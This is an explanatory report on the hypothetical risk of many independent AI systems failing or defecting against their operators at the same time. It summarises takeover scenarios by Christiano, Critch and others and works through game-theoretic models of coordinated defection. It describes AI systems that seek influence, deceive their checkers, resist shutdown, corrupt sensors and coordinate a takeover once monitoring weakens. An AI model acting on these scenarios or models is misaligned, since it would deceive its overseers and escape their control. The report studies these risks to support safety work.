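# Rapid catastrophe from the simultaneous failure of many independent AI systems

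## What it means for many AI systems to fail at once

Rapid catastrophe from simultaneous failure is a hypothetical event in which many AI systems, belonging to different companies or users, break down or turn against their operators at about the same time and do damage faster than people can repair it. No single system has to seize power. In the more familiar AI catastrophe scenario, one very capable system outwits everyone, and much of the field's vocabulary developed around that scenario.

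Suppose that on a hot weekday morning a freight broker's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) start cancelling pickup appointments. Twenty minutes later, another company's payment agents start withholding money from hauliers and paying some suppliers twice. Within the hour, a third company's AI dispatcher orders generators on a regional power grid to shut down while demand is still rising. Engineers at each company notice a fault in their own system and look for its cause in their own logs.

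The case is fictional, but each part has some precedent. C.H. Robinson (2026), an American freight broker, reports using hundreds of connected AI agents that quote prices in 32 seconds, process orders in 90 and book appointments across 42,000 locations. Mastercard (2026) announced live payments by AI agents in Latin America and the Caribbean, involving 17 banks and payment firms. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes how an AI dispatch agent in one Chinese county responded to a surge of solar power on a June day by ordering hydropower units to halt and changing how five power lines operated. Great Britain's grid operator, NESO, is working with Tapestry, an Alphabet venture, on software to improve the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries.

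Power is still the weakest part of the case. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Inconsistent and unauditable outputs limit wider use. The engineers in the example would need to trace what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why, but one expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to do this.

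One failure of this kind would be expensive but probably survivable. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guessed that people would probably have been all right even if every deep-learning system of that time had turned on them at once. He worried about a later world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, make most trades, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. One misbehaving system would matter little there, because the others would oppose it or flag it for humans. The danger would come from "simultaneous failures across many systems". In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), he called this a correlated automation failure and placed the danger at the point where society could no longer recover from one.

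*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to an existential outcome into steps: real-world harm, its spread, the failure of intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and the failure of recovery. Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next, so showing that many systems can fail together supports the early steps but provides little evidence that recovery would fail.

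### Malfunction and defection

Engineers facing the three failures would want to know whether the systems were broken or hostile. A system is usually called misaligned, in a loose sense, when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, calls a system misaligned only when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If the system causes harm without realising it, the plan calls that a mistake. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it did not know needed maintenance.

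They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a system acting on a learned bias that works like an instinct and a system whose training has led it to believe that some harmful act is good. They also say that the two categories overlap.

Here, a malfunction is a failure with no intent behind it, and a defection is a system's deliberate turn against its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the heading "malfunctions" more broadly, to cover fabricated information, flawed code, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

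The distinction affects how people should respond. For accidents, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance, like the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange. They suit accidents because the trouble stops once the connection that sustains it is cut. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do and might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation against it, up to shutting down networks or power. Cutting the link between the two systems might end the freight episode if the agents were reacting to missing payments, but it might achieve very little if both had defected.

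Shah and colleagues' plan leaves out mistakes and what they call structural risks, two categories that cover much of the subject of this report. They leave out mistakes because they argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. That seems fair for one system but is less convincing for many copies of one model. Unlike a thousand tired dispatchers, who make different errors on different days, a thousand copies of a model may make the same error on the same day. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

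In a treacherous turn, as plex defines it in *Treacherous Turn*, one advanced AI pretends to be aligned while it is weak and turns on humanity once it has enough power to do so without risk. If that AI also sabotaged other companies' systems, the result would look like many failures from outside. Scenarios are called unipolar when one AI system ends up with decisive power and multipolar when many share it, but these terms don't describe how many systems fail.

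People who study these scenarios put some hope in warning shots, smaller failures that reveal a danger early enough for people to respond. If the freight agents had failed alone a month earlier, and someone had traced the fault to a component that the payment agents also used, that failure would have been a warning shot. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano points out that a society that catches its small failures promptly may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

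### What "independent" and "simultaneous" mean

Two AI systems can be independent because different organisations developed them, or because different users deployed them with no operator in common. Systems are often independent in one sense but not the other. For example, a broker and a payments firm that have never dealt with each other may deploy their agents separately but build them on the same model. These agents share much of their lineage, meaning the base model, developer and training data from which a deployed system descends.

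Neither sense guarantees statistical independence, in which one system's failure makes another's no more likely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, lists a "model monoculture" among the conditions that make errors spread. Agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so one is less likely to notice another's mistakes. A company that uses a second such agent to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Separate development removes the shared model, but two developers may still use similar training data and methods. How much this makes their systems fail in the same ways is an empirical question. Homogeneity is the general term for how alike systems are, and any claim about it should specify in what respect, since two systems can share training data but have different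 goals.

The definition of "simultaneous" should also depend on human response time rather than a fixed length of time. Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss of control include AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee them, and Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Let the first failure begin at time *t*, and let *R* be the time people need to detect and correct it. Any failure that begins between *t* and *t* + *R* counts as simultaneous with the first.

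On this definition, whether two failures are simultaneous depends on how long the first goes uncorrected. If the freight company takes seven days to find its fault, a payment failure on the fifth day is part of the same event. But if an automatic cut-off stops the freight agents and fixes the fault within a minute, a payment failure twenty minutes later is a separate incident. The systems keep working until someone notices a fault. If wrong prices go unnoticed for an hour, an agent that takes 32 seconds to produce a quote can issue more than a hundred, one after another.

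*R* depends on how people have set up their systems. For example, it is shorter if there are circuit breakers and longer if nobody can interpret the logs. In the world Christiano describes, AI systems do most of the monitoring, so *R* has no upper limit if the monitors fail along with everything else.

A failure begins when a system's behaviour changes, which may be long after the flaw entered it. A flaw can go unnoticed in thousands of deployments until a date, an event or a particular input triggers it. Flaws that developers introduced years apart can then cause failures that begin in the same second.

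### Three routes to simultaneity

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because they all contain or depend on the same thing. After a power cut, every oven clock on the street shows the wrong time, though no clock affected any other. With AI, the shared cause could be a faulty model update that reaches the freight, payment and power companies on the same morning. Sienicki and Sienicki write more generally that when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures may become correlated.

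In a cascade, one system's failure changes the conditions in which others operate, which can cause them to fail too. In the example, the payment agents might fail first. Unpaid hauliers might then turn down loads, and the freight agents, which had never handled so many refusals, might start cancelling everything. Small cascades already occur inside teams of AI agents, when one agent passes on an error and the next accepts it as valid input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. The study shows that a checking step can miss errors, but it measured one short chain of agents working on one task, so it is weak evidence about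 whole economies.

In coordinated defection, several AI systems defect together because each expects the others to, and they don't need to communicate to do so. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. As long as the others would crush any system that rebelled, rebelling is a losing move and every system behaves well. Once each expects the rest to join in, they may all behave badly, even though none of them has changed what it wants. This route requires systems that are already misaligned and able to reason about one another, while the other two routes require neither.

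A common cause can lead to either malfunction or defection. A faulty update would make systems malfunction, while a shared training method could give them all the same unwanted goal. The routes to simultaneous failure can also combine. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, and the disturbance pushes others outside the conditions they trained for, so they fail too. By then, systems that had sought influence all along have stopped behaving as intended, because they now have more to gain from whatever follows the catastrophe. Christiano adds that the immediate results might be hard to tell from the breakdown of any other complex system.

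### Speed of capability and speed of collapse

A 2021 classification uses three variables to sort seven prominent stories of AI takeover. Takeover here means that AI systems with goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future.

Speed refers to whether AI capabilities jump far faster than past progress would suggest. The number of systems refers to whether one AI takes over or many do. Alignment covers which unwanted goals the systems pursue and how they got them. In an outer alignment failure, developers train the system on the wrong objective and it learns that objective faithfully. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns a different objective from the one it was trained on.

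"Speed" can be confusing here because it describes how fast capabilities grow before the disaster, not how long the disaster takes. The table adds a column for the disaster's duration. Three of the seven stories are by Christiano. Two are the parts of *What failure looks like*, and the third is a later story in which people patch one accident after another.

| Story | Growth of capability | Systems that take control | How people lose control |
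|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Suddenly, soon after the jump |
| Flash economy | Jump within months | Many | Dependence by the second year, then gradual loss of land, water and air |
| *What failure looks like*, part I | Gradual | Many | Gradually, with no identifiable moment |
| Christiano's later story | Gradual | Many | Open seizure, after years of patched accidents |
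| Production web | Gradual | Many | Gradually, as industry uses up what humans need |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | Gradual | Many | Suddenly, in a cascade during some other crisis |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One | One system pulls ahead, then seizes control |

Part II of *What failure looks like*, the closest of the seven to the subject here, describes a world where AI capabilities grow slowly. Reliance on AI builds up over years, in steps small enough to look reasonable, and the collapse comes quickly once a shock arrives. Evidence that AI progress is gradual therefore gives limited reassurance about sudden collapse, because gradual progress leaves time to install the systems everywhere as well as to study and repair them.

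Of the seven stories, only the flash economy combines a jump in capability with many systems, and its ending is one of the slow ones. None has many systems jump in capability together and then cause a collapse within days. This gap reflects what people have written and isn't direct evidence of how likely such a case is. One argument that it is improbable is that a very fast jump leaves little time for many systems to spread through the economy. Christiano concedes that the broad deployment in his own story becomes less likely as progress speeds up. The argument is weaker if AI is already widely used before the jump and several developers reach it at about the same time.

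The 2021 classification also names two variables whose effects it leaves for later work: how alike the AI systems are, and whether they cooperate or fight. Common-cause failure and coordinated defection depend most on these variables.

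## Scenario arguments: how gradual reliance on AI could end in sudden collapse

Part II of *What failure looks like* is the fullest account of how AI systems could spread slowly and then fail together. Christiano wrote it to replace the stock image of one malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. He conceded that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he didn't offer the scenario as a forecast. Its argument has quite a few steps and combines two kinds of failure that need different evidence.

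### From training to collapse

Machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies (rules that turn what a system observes into what it does) and keeps adjusting the ones that score well on some objective. Christiano argues that once some of these policies understand the world well enough to plan, a few may aim at influence, such as money, authority or control of equipment. Such a policy would do its assigned work well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. It would score about as well as a policy that aimed only at the work, so training would not remove it.

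Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One worry is that influence is useful for a great many goals, while only a narrow range of goals would match what the developers intended. But training changes policies gradually, and a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. That protection could weaken later, because in a more sophisticated system that still understands its goal imperfectly, slightly more influence-seeking would raise the score as much as slightly better understanding. Christiano finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking appears by default, and possible, but less likely, that it appears almost every time even when developers try hard to prevent it.

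A commenter objected, citing a program that learned to race a boat in a video game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the course. The commenter argued that it should have finished the race if satisfying its developers had been the best way to go on collecting. Christiano replied that he mainly meant influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, after first appearing by chance, rather than a system that starts with a goal and works out that influence would serve it. That answers the objection, but his argument then depends heavily on how often training produces influence-seeking policies, which nobody had measured. He has a good argument that training would fail to remove such policies and a weaker one that it would produce many of them.

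Christiano thinks that checking AI systems and promoting the ones that behave well could backfire, because it makes seeming well-behaved the best strategy for gaining influence. Checks also depend on the checker understanding more than the system it checks. When AI systems understand more than people, the checkers have to be AI systems too, and their training carries the same risk. In his 2023 talk, Christiano added that people now often need to understand a field quite well to apply AI in it, and that AI may take over this work.

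Meanwhile the systems are useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People deal with each case, and many understand the general danger. But nobody can say how large it is, and a thorough remedy might be expensive, so reliance on the systems keeps growing.

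In Christiano's scenario, society eventually becomes unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, perhaps without any visible sign of the change. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a catastrophe than from cooperating with human institutions. Christiano expects the catastrophe to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a crisis makes society lose its ability to recover sooner than it otherwise would, and also causes the first disruption.

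The shock then sets off a cascade. For example, if a cyberattack closed a port, freight agents might meet delays and refusals unlike anything in their training data and make odd bookings, which would feed into payment systems. People would fail too, out of fear and because they had lost their ordinary incentives. Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it has no effect. Any emergency response may then run into the same problem.

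### Malfunction explains the collapse and defection explains its permanence

Christiano's story includes both brittle systems that malfunction when conditions change and influence-seeking systems that defect when defection becomes advantageous. These two kinds of failure require different steps.

| Step | Collapse through malfunction | Defection by influence-seeking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training keeps influence-seeking policies | Unnecessary | Essential |
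| Automated oversight comes under the same pressure | Unnecessary, since monitors can simply break | Essential, or people could find and remove the systems |
| People patch small failures | Contributes, because reliance grows | Contributes, because the systems that remain are harder to catch |
| Society loses the ability to recover | Needed only for a permanent loss | Essential, because it changes the payoff |
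| A crisis supplies a shock | Essential | Helpful, though very capable systems could manage without one |
| Failures compound as conditions change | Essential, unless the shock disables most systems directly | Helpful, because it weakens the human response |

Malfunction explains why the collapse would be fast, but it does not explain well why it would be permanent. Engineers could restore last month's version of a broken dispatch program or go back to using the telephone, and the program would not resist. Christiano says only that people could hardly withstand such a failure unaided unless they had first made a large, expensive effort to reduce their dependence. Influence-seeking explains the permanence better, because some of the systems would still work after the collapse, pursue their own ends and be too sophisticated for people to remove. Christiano calls this the key difference from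 a normal accident or conflict.

Brittle systems and heavy dependence could be enough to cause a collapse, so someone who doubts that training produces influence-seeking systems still has reason to worry about one. They can be more hopeful about rebuilding, however.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe even without influence-seeking systems. On this "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, misinformation and security failures, gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust. A modest disturbance then sets off failures that spread and reinforce one another until civilisation collapses beyond recovery. This is close to part II without the defection. Whether the collapse is permanent then depends on how weak society has become, which seems harder to establish than the presence of an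 opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that severe disasters in the past caused enormous losses without permanently ending every prospect of recovery, though they add that this guarantees nothing about future disasters.

### A fast story with a slow ending

A sudden gain in AI capability can also lead to a slow catastrophe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a "flash economy" that takes shape in about a year. A company launches a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build autonomous organisations that broker deals and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many can model human institutions extremely reliably, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Later that year one of them starts a free housing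 programme that grows from 10,000 houses a day to 100,000, and the public is delighted.

In the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and agree to take one sector each to avoid conflict. People eventually realise that this economy is not preserving the conditions they need to survive. By then they depend on it for basic needs and can't get past its defences. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

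Critch's story involves no simultaneous failure, because the organisations go on doing what they were trained to do. How slow the ending would be is debatable. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. At that rate, ten days of unchecked growth would turn one factory into about 60 million. The first organisations all use the same free bargaining software, so one flaw in it could make them all fail at once, but such a flaw plays no part in the story's ending.

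Critch's shorter "flash war" story is closer to a rapid catastrophe. Two countries each build an AI system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything available. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision under public instructions to retaliate, and the outcome is the same. One malfunction is enough because each country deters the other by threatening annihilation, so retaliation doesn't require a second malfunction.

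Slow stories also vary in their endings. Critch's "Production Web" ends like the flash economy, but Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) ends with machines seizing control. They corrupt or destroy the sensors people rely on and leave humans dead or powerless, while every report still shows that all is well. Christiano doubts that a real society would be as competent as the one in this story. In a messier version that he mentions but doesn't develop, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, and civilisation collapses much earlier.

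### Why people would keep deploying the systems

A slow scenario needs an explanation for why people keep using dangerous technology for years. A follow-up to the 2021 classification describes this as a tradeoff between assumptions. Fast scenarios assume that AI systems can seize power from a weak starting position. In slow scenarios, the systems get much of their power because people hand it to them, which requires strong competitive pressure and a poor response to warnings.

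Part II depends on an especially poor response because its early failures are so alarming. A police system that seizes property and resists shutdown is harder to ignore than a factory that misreports its output. But the systems in part II can be less capable, because they act when society is already weak and they hold useful positions in it.

History gives mixed evidence on whether people would keep relying on AI despite the risks. After 1945, governments refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars where they might have brought a temporary advantage. But large greenhouse gas emissions have continued, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments gave it high-level attention from the late 1960s. The climate comparison fits AI best if the benefits come early and the harms come late and fall mostly on outsiders. An AI police system that turned on its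 own city would immediately harm the people who had deployed it. On that reasoning, the early failures in part II ought to provoke a strong response, which counts against the story.

Part of the answer depends on how well small repairs work. The worst case is that repairs succeed on weaker systems, which encourages people to deploy more, and then fail on stronger ones. If repairs never worked, repeated accidents would probably persuade governments to stop. There might also be no warning, because systems able to foresee that misbehaviour would get them shut down could behave well until they were strong enough to resist. Or early accidents might destroy enough infrastructure and trust to make a response harder, much as in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

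### Objections and replies

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and lead them to overlook others. Dai listed several, including an economy whose AI systems merge until one of them controls everything and makes a treacherous turn. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He thought merging would compound the risk without changing its broad outline. He also preferred a business-as-usual story because it lets people separate doubts about whether any risk exists from doubts about aggravating factors such as very fast progress or war. Merging matters more for simultaneous failure, however, because it could turn many independent systems into one before the collapse begins.

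Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's essay hid the role of force. A Vox article had described its scenarios as human irrelevance and social breakdown, with no robot armies taking over. Shulman read the scenarios as ending with AI systems controlling military power that people could not defeat even if they united.

Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, but he still didn't want to centre the story on armies. He argued that failure would probably come before machines could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for people to lose than in a clean war. He also argued that emphasising such a war would make unity and stability look like a solution when they only buy time. He and Shulman agree on most of the substance. If Shulman is right about the end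 state, a collapse of freight, payments and power would not allow a permanent takeover unless AI systems also gained control of armed force.

Richard Ngo questioned whether influence-seeking systems would change sides, because the most influential ones have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have a reason to police one another. Ngo added that society might also be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Dai answered that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought acting together would be hard for systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy for those about as powerful as countries. Christiano doesn't specify in his essay which level of power he has in mind.

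### The story as a failure analysis

A later commenter reread *What failure looks like* looking for examples of influence-seeking systems and found the account too vague to use. The passage on cascading failures doesn't describe what the failing systems do, or distinguish shocks that society could survive from those it couldn't. It also leaves open whether AI would need control of armies or of basic infrastructure. The commenter became less confident in the scenario as a result.

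Sienicki and Sienicki provide a more exact test. They argue that anyone who claims one action by an AI system could start a large cascade should identify the initiating action, the mechanism that spreads the harm and the barriers that would have to fail. They treat the failure of recovery as a separate step.

Christiano names war, disaster and cyberattack as starting points, which is plausible, but he doesn't say which AI systems would fail first or what they would do. This is a serious omission because a small disruption in a critical service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated component, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. For example, a freight agent that cancels a thousand pickups may be less dangerous than a grid dispatcher that switches off one generator at the wrong moment.

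His account of how harm spreads is stronger, since automated systems have already produced smaller cascades in financial markets and computer networks. But a war could also push thousands of systems outside their familiar conditions at once, which would be a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that correlated failures alone don't demonstrate a cascade. The difference matters in an emergency, because circuit breakers do little for systems that a common shock has already disabled. A fuller account would trace which services depend on which, including loops, such as a communications failure that delays repairs to the communications network.

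Christiano's case is strongest against the monitoring barrier, because his argument about automated oversight explains why the monitors might fail along with the systems they watch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for AI safety techniques in general, since layering them adds much less protection if they all fail in the same circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that shutdown, a separate barrier, works when people can spot the dangerous activity in time, reach the components responsible and stop them without creating a greater hazard. Heavy dependence undermines the last condition. For example, a city can safely switch off the AI that runs its power grid only if it has another way to run the grid.

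Christiano says little about other barriers, such as manual procedures, alternative suppliers and limits on what a system may do without approval. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a model fails from the chance that its failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. Operators can make a failure less likely to cause harm even if the model fails as often as before. The scenario in Part II therefore requires that people rely on brittle models and that, across much of the economy, these barriers have been removed or no longer work.

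Christiano argues that the collapse would be permanent because the surviving influence-seeking systems would prevent recovery. This argument is only as strong as his claim that training produces such systems. Without them, a case for permanence would have to explain why the human survivors could never rebuild with the knowledge and equipment they had left, and Part II contains no such explanation.

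## Game theory: why misaligned AI systems might defect together

Richard Ngo doubted Part II because he thought influential AI systems would have reason to police one another. In his 2023 talk, Christiano accepts that something like this holds while people are firmly in control. But once AI systems could win by acting together, each would have reason to join a takeover if and only if the others were going to join too.

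His comparison with a revolt then amounts to a game with two equilibria, one in which every system stays loyal and one in which they all defect. In an equilibrium, no system gains by changing its behaviour alone.

All this assumes that the systems want to take over, and the talk describes two ways training could produce such systems. A system that learns to get high scores might discover that the most reliable way to get them is to control the measurements and anyone who could later revise them. Or a system might want something unrelated and score well only so that training leaves it unchanged. Christiano put the probability of outcomes like these at "tens of percent", and thought that if the problem is real, researchers would probably see clear experimental evidence of it first.

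### A worked case

Suppose that, compared with staying loyal, a system gains *B* if it joins a takeover that succeeds and loses *C* if it joins one that fails. If it estimates the chance of success at *p*, its expected gain from joining is *pB* and its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Joining is the better choice for the system when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

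Suppose *B* is 1 and *C* is 9, so a system loses nine times as much from failure as it gains from success. It then joins only if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.9. Now suppose there are 100 such systems, all misaligned, and a takeover needs 60 of them. Nobody joining is an equilibrium, because a lone defector would be 59 short and lose 9. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium, because a system that held back would give up a certain gain of 1.

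In between, the outcome depends on how confident the systems are about one another. Suppose each system thinks every other one will join with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 60%, the chance that at least 59 others join is about 58%, so the system stays loyal. At 70%, the chance is about 99%, and it joins. The tipping point is near 65%. Below it, each system's caution gives the others reason to be cautious, and above it, each system's willingness to join gives the others reason to join.

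Christiano suggests that a war could move systems from one equilibrium to the other, because people would be slower to notice and correct strange behaviour. In the model, such a crisis would reduce the number of systems needed for a takeover, what a system loses if the takeover fails, or both.

| Systems a takeover needs | Loss from failure (*C*) | Chance of success a system requires | Tipping point: chance that each other system joins |
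|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 90% | 65% |
| 60 | 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 20 | 9 | 90% | 24% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 19% |

The number of defectors needed matters far more here than the penalty. Cutting the penalty from 9 to 1 barely moves the tipping point, while cutting the number needed from 60 to 20 lowers it by about 40 percentage points. This result fits the talk's claim that loyalty becomes less stable as takeover becomes easier, because a smaller group of defectors can then show the others how the takeover is likely to turn out. The result also suggests that harsher penalties for rebellious systems would add little once those systems were fairly sure that the others would defect too.

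Among other simplifications, the model treats *B* as a fixed number, but *B* is the difference between what a system would gain from a takeover and what it already gets from loyal service. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this comparison into how satisfied the system is with its best loyal option, how much it wants the power on offer, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing. Developers could try to change any of these. *B* also shrinks if systems with different goals have to divide the winnings, and halving it raises the chance of success that a system requires from 90% to about 95%.

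### How one defection could lead to another

AI systems needn't all decide to defect at the same time. Christiano describes a loss of control in which a few systems start behaving strangely, the world looks more disordered, and other systems conclude that order is breaking down and take what they can. Some systems might also tell the others that it is time to defect.

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks for that person. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would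 join the first rioter, even though the crowd's average threshold would be almost the same.

Everyone joins only if there is no gap like this anywhere. At each level of participation, more people must be willing to act than are already acting. High average willingness isn't enough. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the example of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Nobody acts, even though they are all eager, because each person needs someone else to go first.

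Similar AI systems may not find it easy to rebel together. In the worked case, a system that waited to see enough defectors to be sure of winning would defect only after 59 others had. If all 100 systems are identical and follow this rule, none starts. In a mixed population, a few reckless systems could defect first, and each further defection could prompt a slightly more cautious system to join. Identical systems would need a signal that they all received, or a way of working out what the others would do.

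Random behaviour can help a cascade get past gaps in the thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes act too early or too late, and let people drop out again. At the lower of the two levels of randomness they used most, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one other person acting has about a 45% chance of joining at each step, so a small gap rarely stops a cascade for long. They found that a little randomness made the outcome less sensitive to small gaps and could also set off a cascade in a group with nobody willing to start. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

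The result is somewhat worrying because AI systems could number in the millions. But in this model, someone who joins a protest too early can go home and try again later. If an AI system defects too early, its operators may shut it down, retrain it and look for the same fault in its copies.

### Public and private signals

In the two-equilibrium model, every system knows how strong human control is and knows that the others know it too. Real systems would probably have slightly different estimates. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains why such small differences can matter so much.

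In their basic example, two investors each choose whether to invest. Investing pays θ, which describes the state of the economy, if the other person also invests, and θ − 1 if not. Staying out pays nothing. If both investors know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

Suppose that each investor sees θ with a small private error. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. An investor whose estimate is just above 0 also stays out, because there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0 and that the other will stay out, so investing is not worth the risk. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, because anyone with an estimate above 1 invests. The two chains of reasoning meet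 at ½, which leaves only one equilibrium, where each person invests if their own estimate is above ½.

Morris and Shin show that a much simpler rule gives the same answer in a wide class of such games. The player assumes that every proportion of others joining is equally likely and chooses the best action on that basis. They call these beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace, who suggested giving equal probabilities to unknown events.

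The rule makes the worked case look safer. If the number of other systems that join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, the chance that at least 59 join is 41%. That is far below the 90% a system requires before joining, so it stays loyal. If a takeover needed only 20 systems, the chance that enough others would join would be 81%, which is still too low. With these payoffs, a system would join only if ten or fewer systems were enough for a takeover.

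Even with a single equilibrium, behavior can change abruptly. Suppose many investors play the same game, and the errors in their estimates of θ have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 2% of them invest when θ is 0.48, and about 98% do when it is 0.52. If AI systems had similarly accurate private estimates of how weak human control was, a small further weakening could lead nearly all of them to defect at about the same time, without any message or public event.

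Less accurate estimates would make the systems' decisions vary more, and public signals would then make more difference. Suppose each of 100 systems finds that its own monitoring software has stopped working but doesn't know whether the others have found the same thing. If a news feed that they all read reports that monitoring has failed everywhere, each system learns about the others' situations and knows that the others have learned about its own. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker repeats something everyone already knew. Traders who care how other traders will respond are reacting partly to the fact that everyone heard the statement.

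Official announcements also make the Laplacian rule a less reliable forecast. *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling* (Edmond, 2018) adds an informed policy-maker who tries to influence the players with signals, and finds that the players' beliefs about one another can differ starkly from the equal-probability benchmark. AI developers and governments would presumably send such signals during a crisis, for example by insisting that everything was under control.

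Private messages would help AI systems coordinate only if the systems believed them. In a version of the investment game that Morris and Shin discuss, the players can tell each other what they have seen. Honest communication can produce the best joint outcome, but it breaks down if each player would gain by staying out after persuading the other to invest, because each then has a reason to exaggerate. An AI system that could earn a reward by exposing rebels would have the same incentive, since it would want the others to commit themselves first.

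### Would similar systems give any warning?

One argument for expecting coordinated defection starts from the fact that training an advanced model costs far more than running it. Its developer can therefore afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license the model than to train their own. Competitors will probably imitate methods that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next and may pass on its flaws.

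On this argument, the systems in use will be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Misaligned systems with similar goals could easily coordinate, so they would defect all at once or not at all, without a warning shot. Getting the first advanced system right would matter a great deal even if AI progress were slow, because its successors would inherit its faults.

A critic objected that similar algorithms needn't lead to similar alignment. Developers fine-tune a base model for different tasks by training it further on different data, which could change the resulting systems' goals. The argument's proponent replied that once a general model can already do all the tasks, fine-tuning mostly determines which one it does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. They also expected similar training to give separate models similar wrong goals, because training favours the simplest goals that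 score well. Experiments can test parts of this disagreement, and its outcome matters more to the argument than the point about costs.

The critic next objected that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Humans are alike in structure and still go to war. Even two identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself, just as two identical misers would fight over one coin. Carlsmith makes the same point with clones of a psychopathic egoist. The proponent answered that AI systems would be much more alike than humans are, and that copies could probably bargain over any selfish goals they had.

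The critic and the proponent disagreed most about warning shots. The critic argued that for there to be none, systems would have to go very suddenly from barely being able to deceive people to carrying out a perfect joint betrayal. The critic thought it more likely that some would try too early and fail, perhaps because they were incompetent or because their developers were about to replace them. The proponent replied that developers would catch incompetent deceivers during training and never deploy them, and that a system facing replacement would have less reason to risk a premature attempt if its successor was likely to share its goals.

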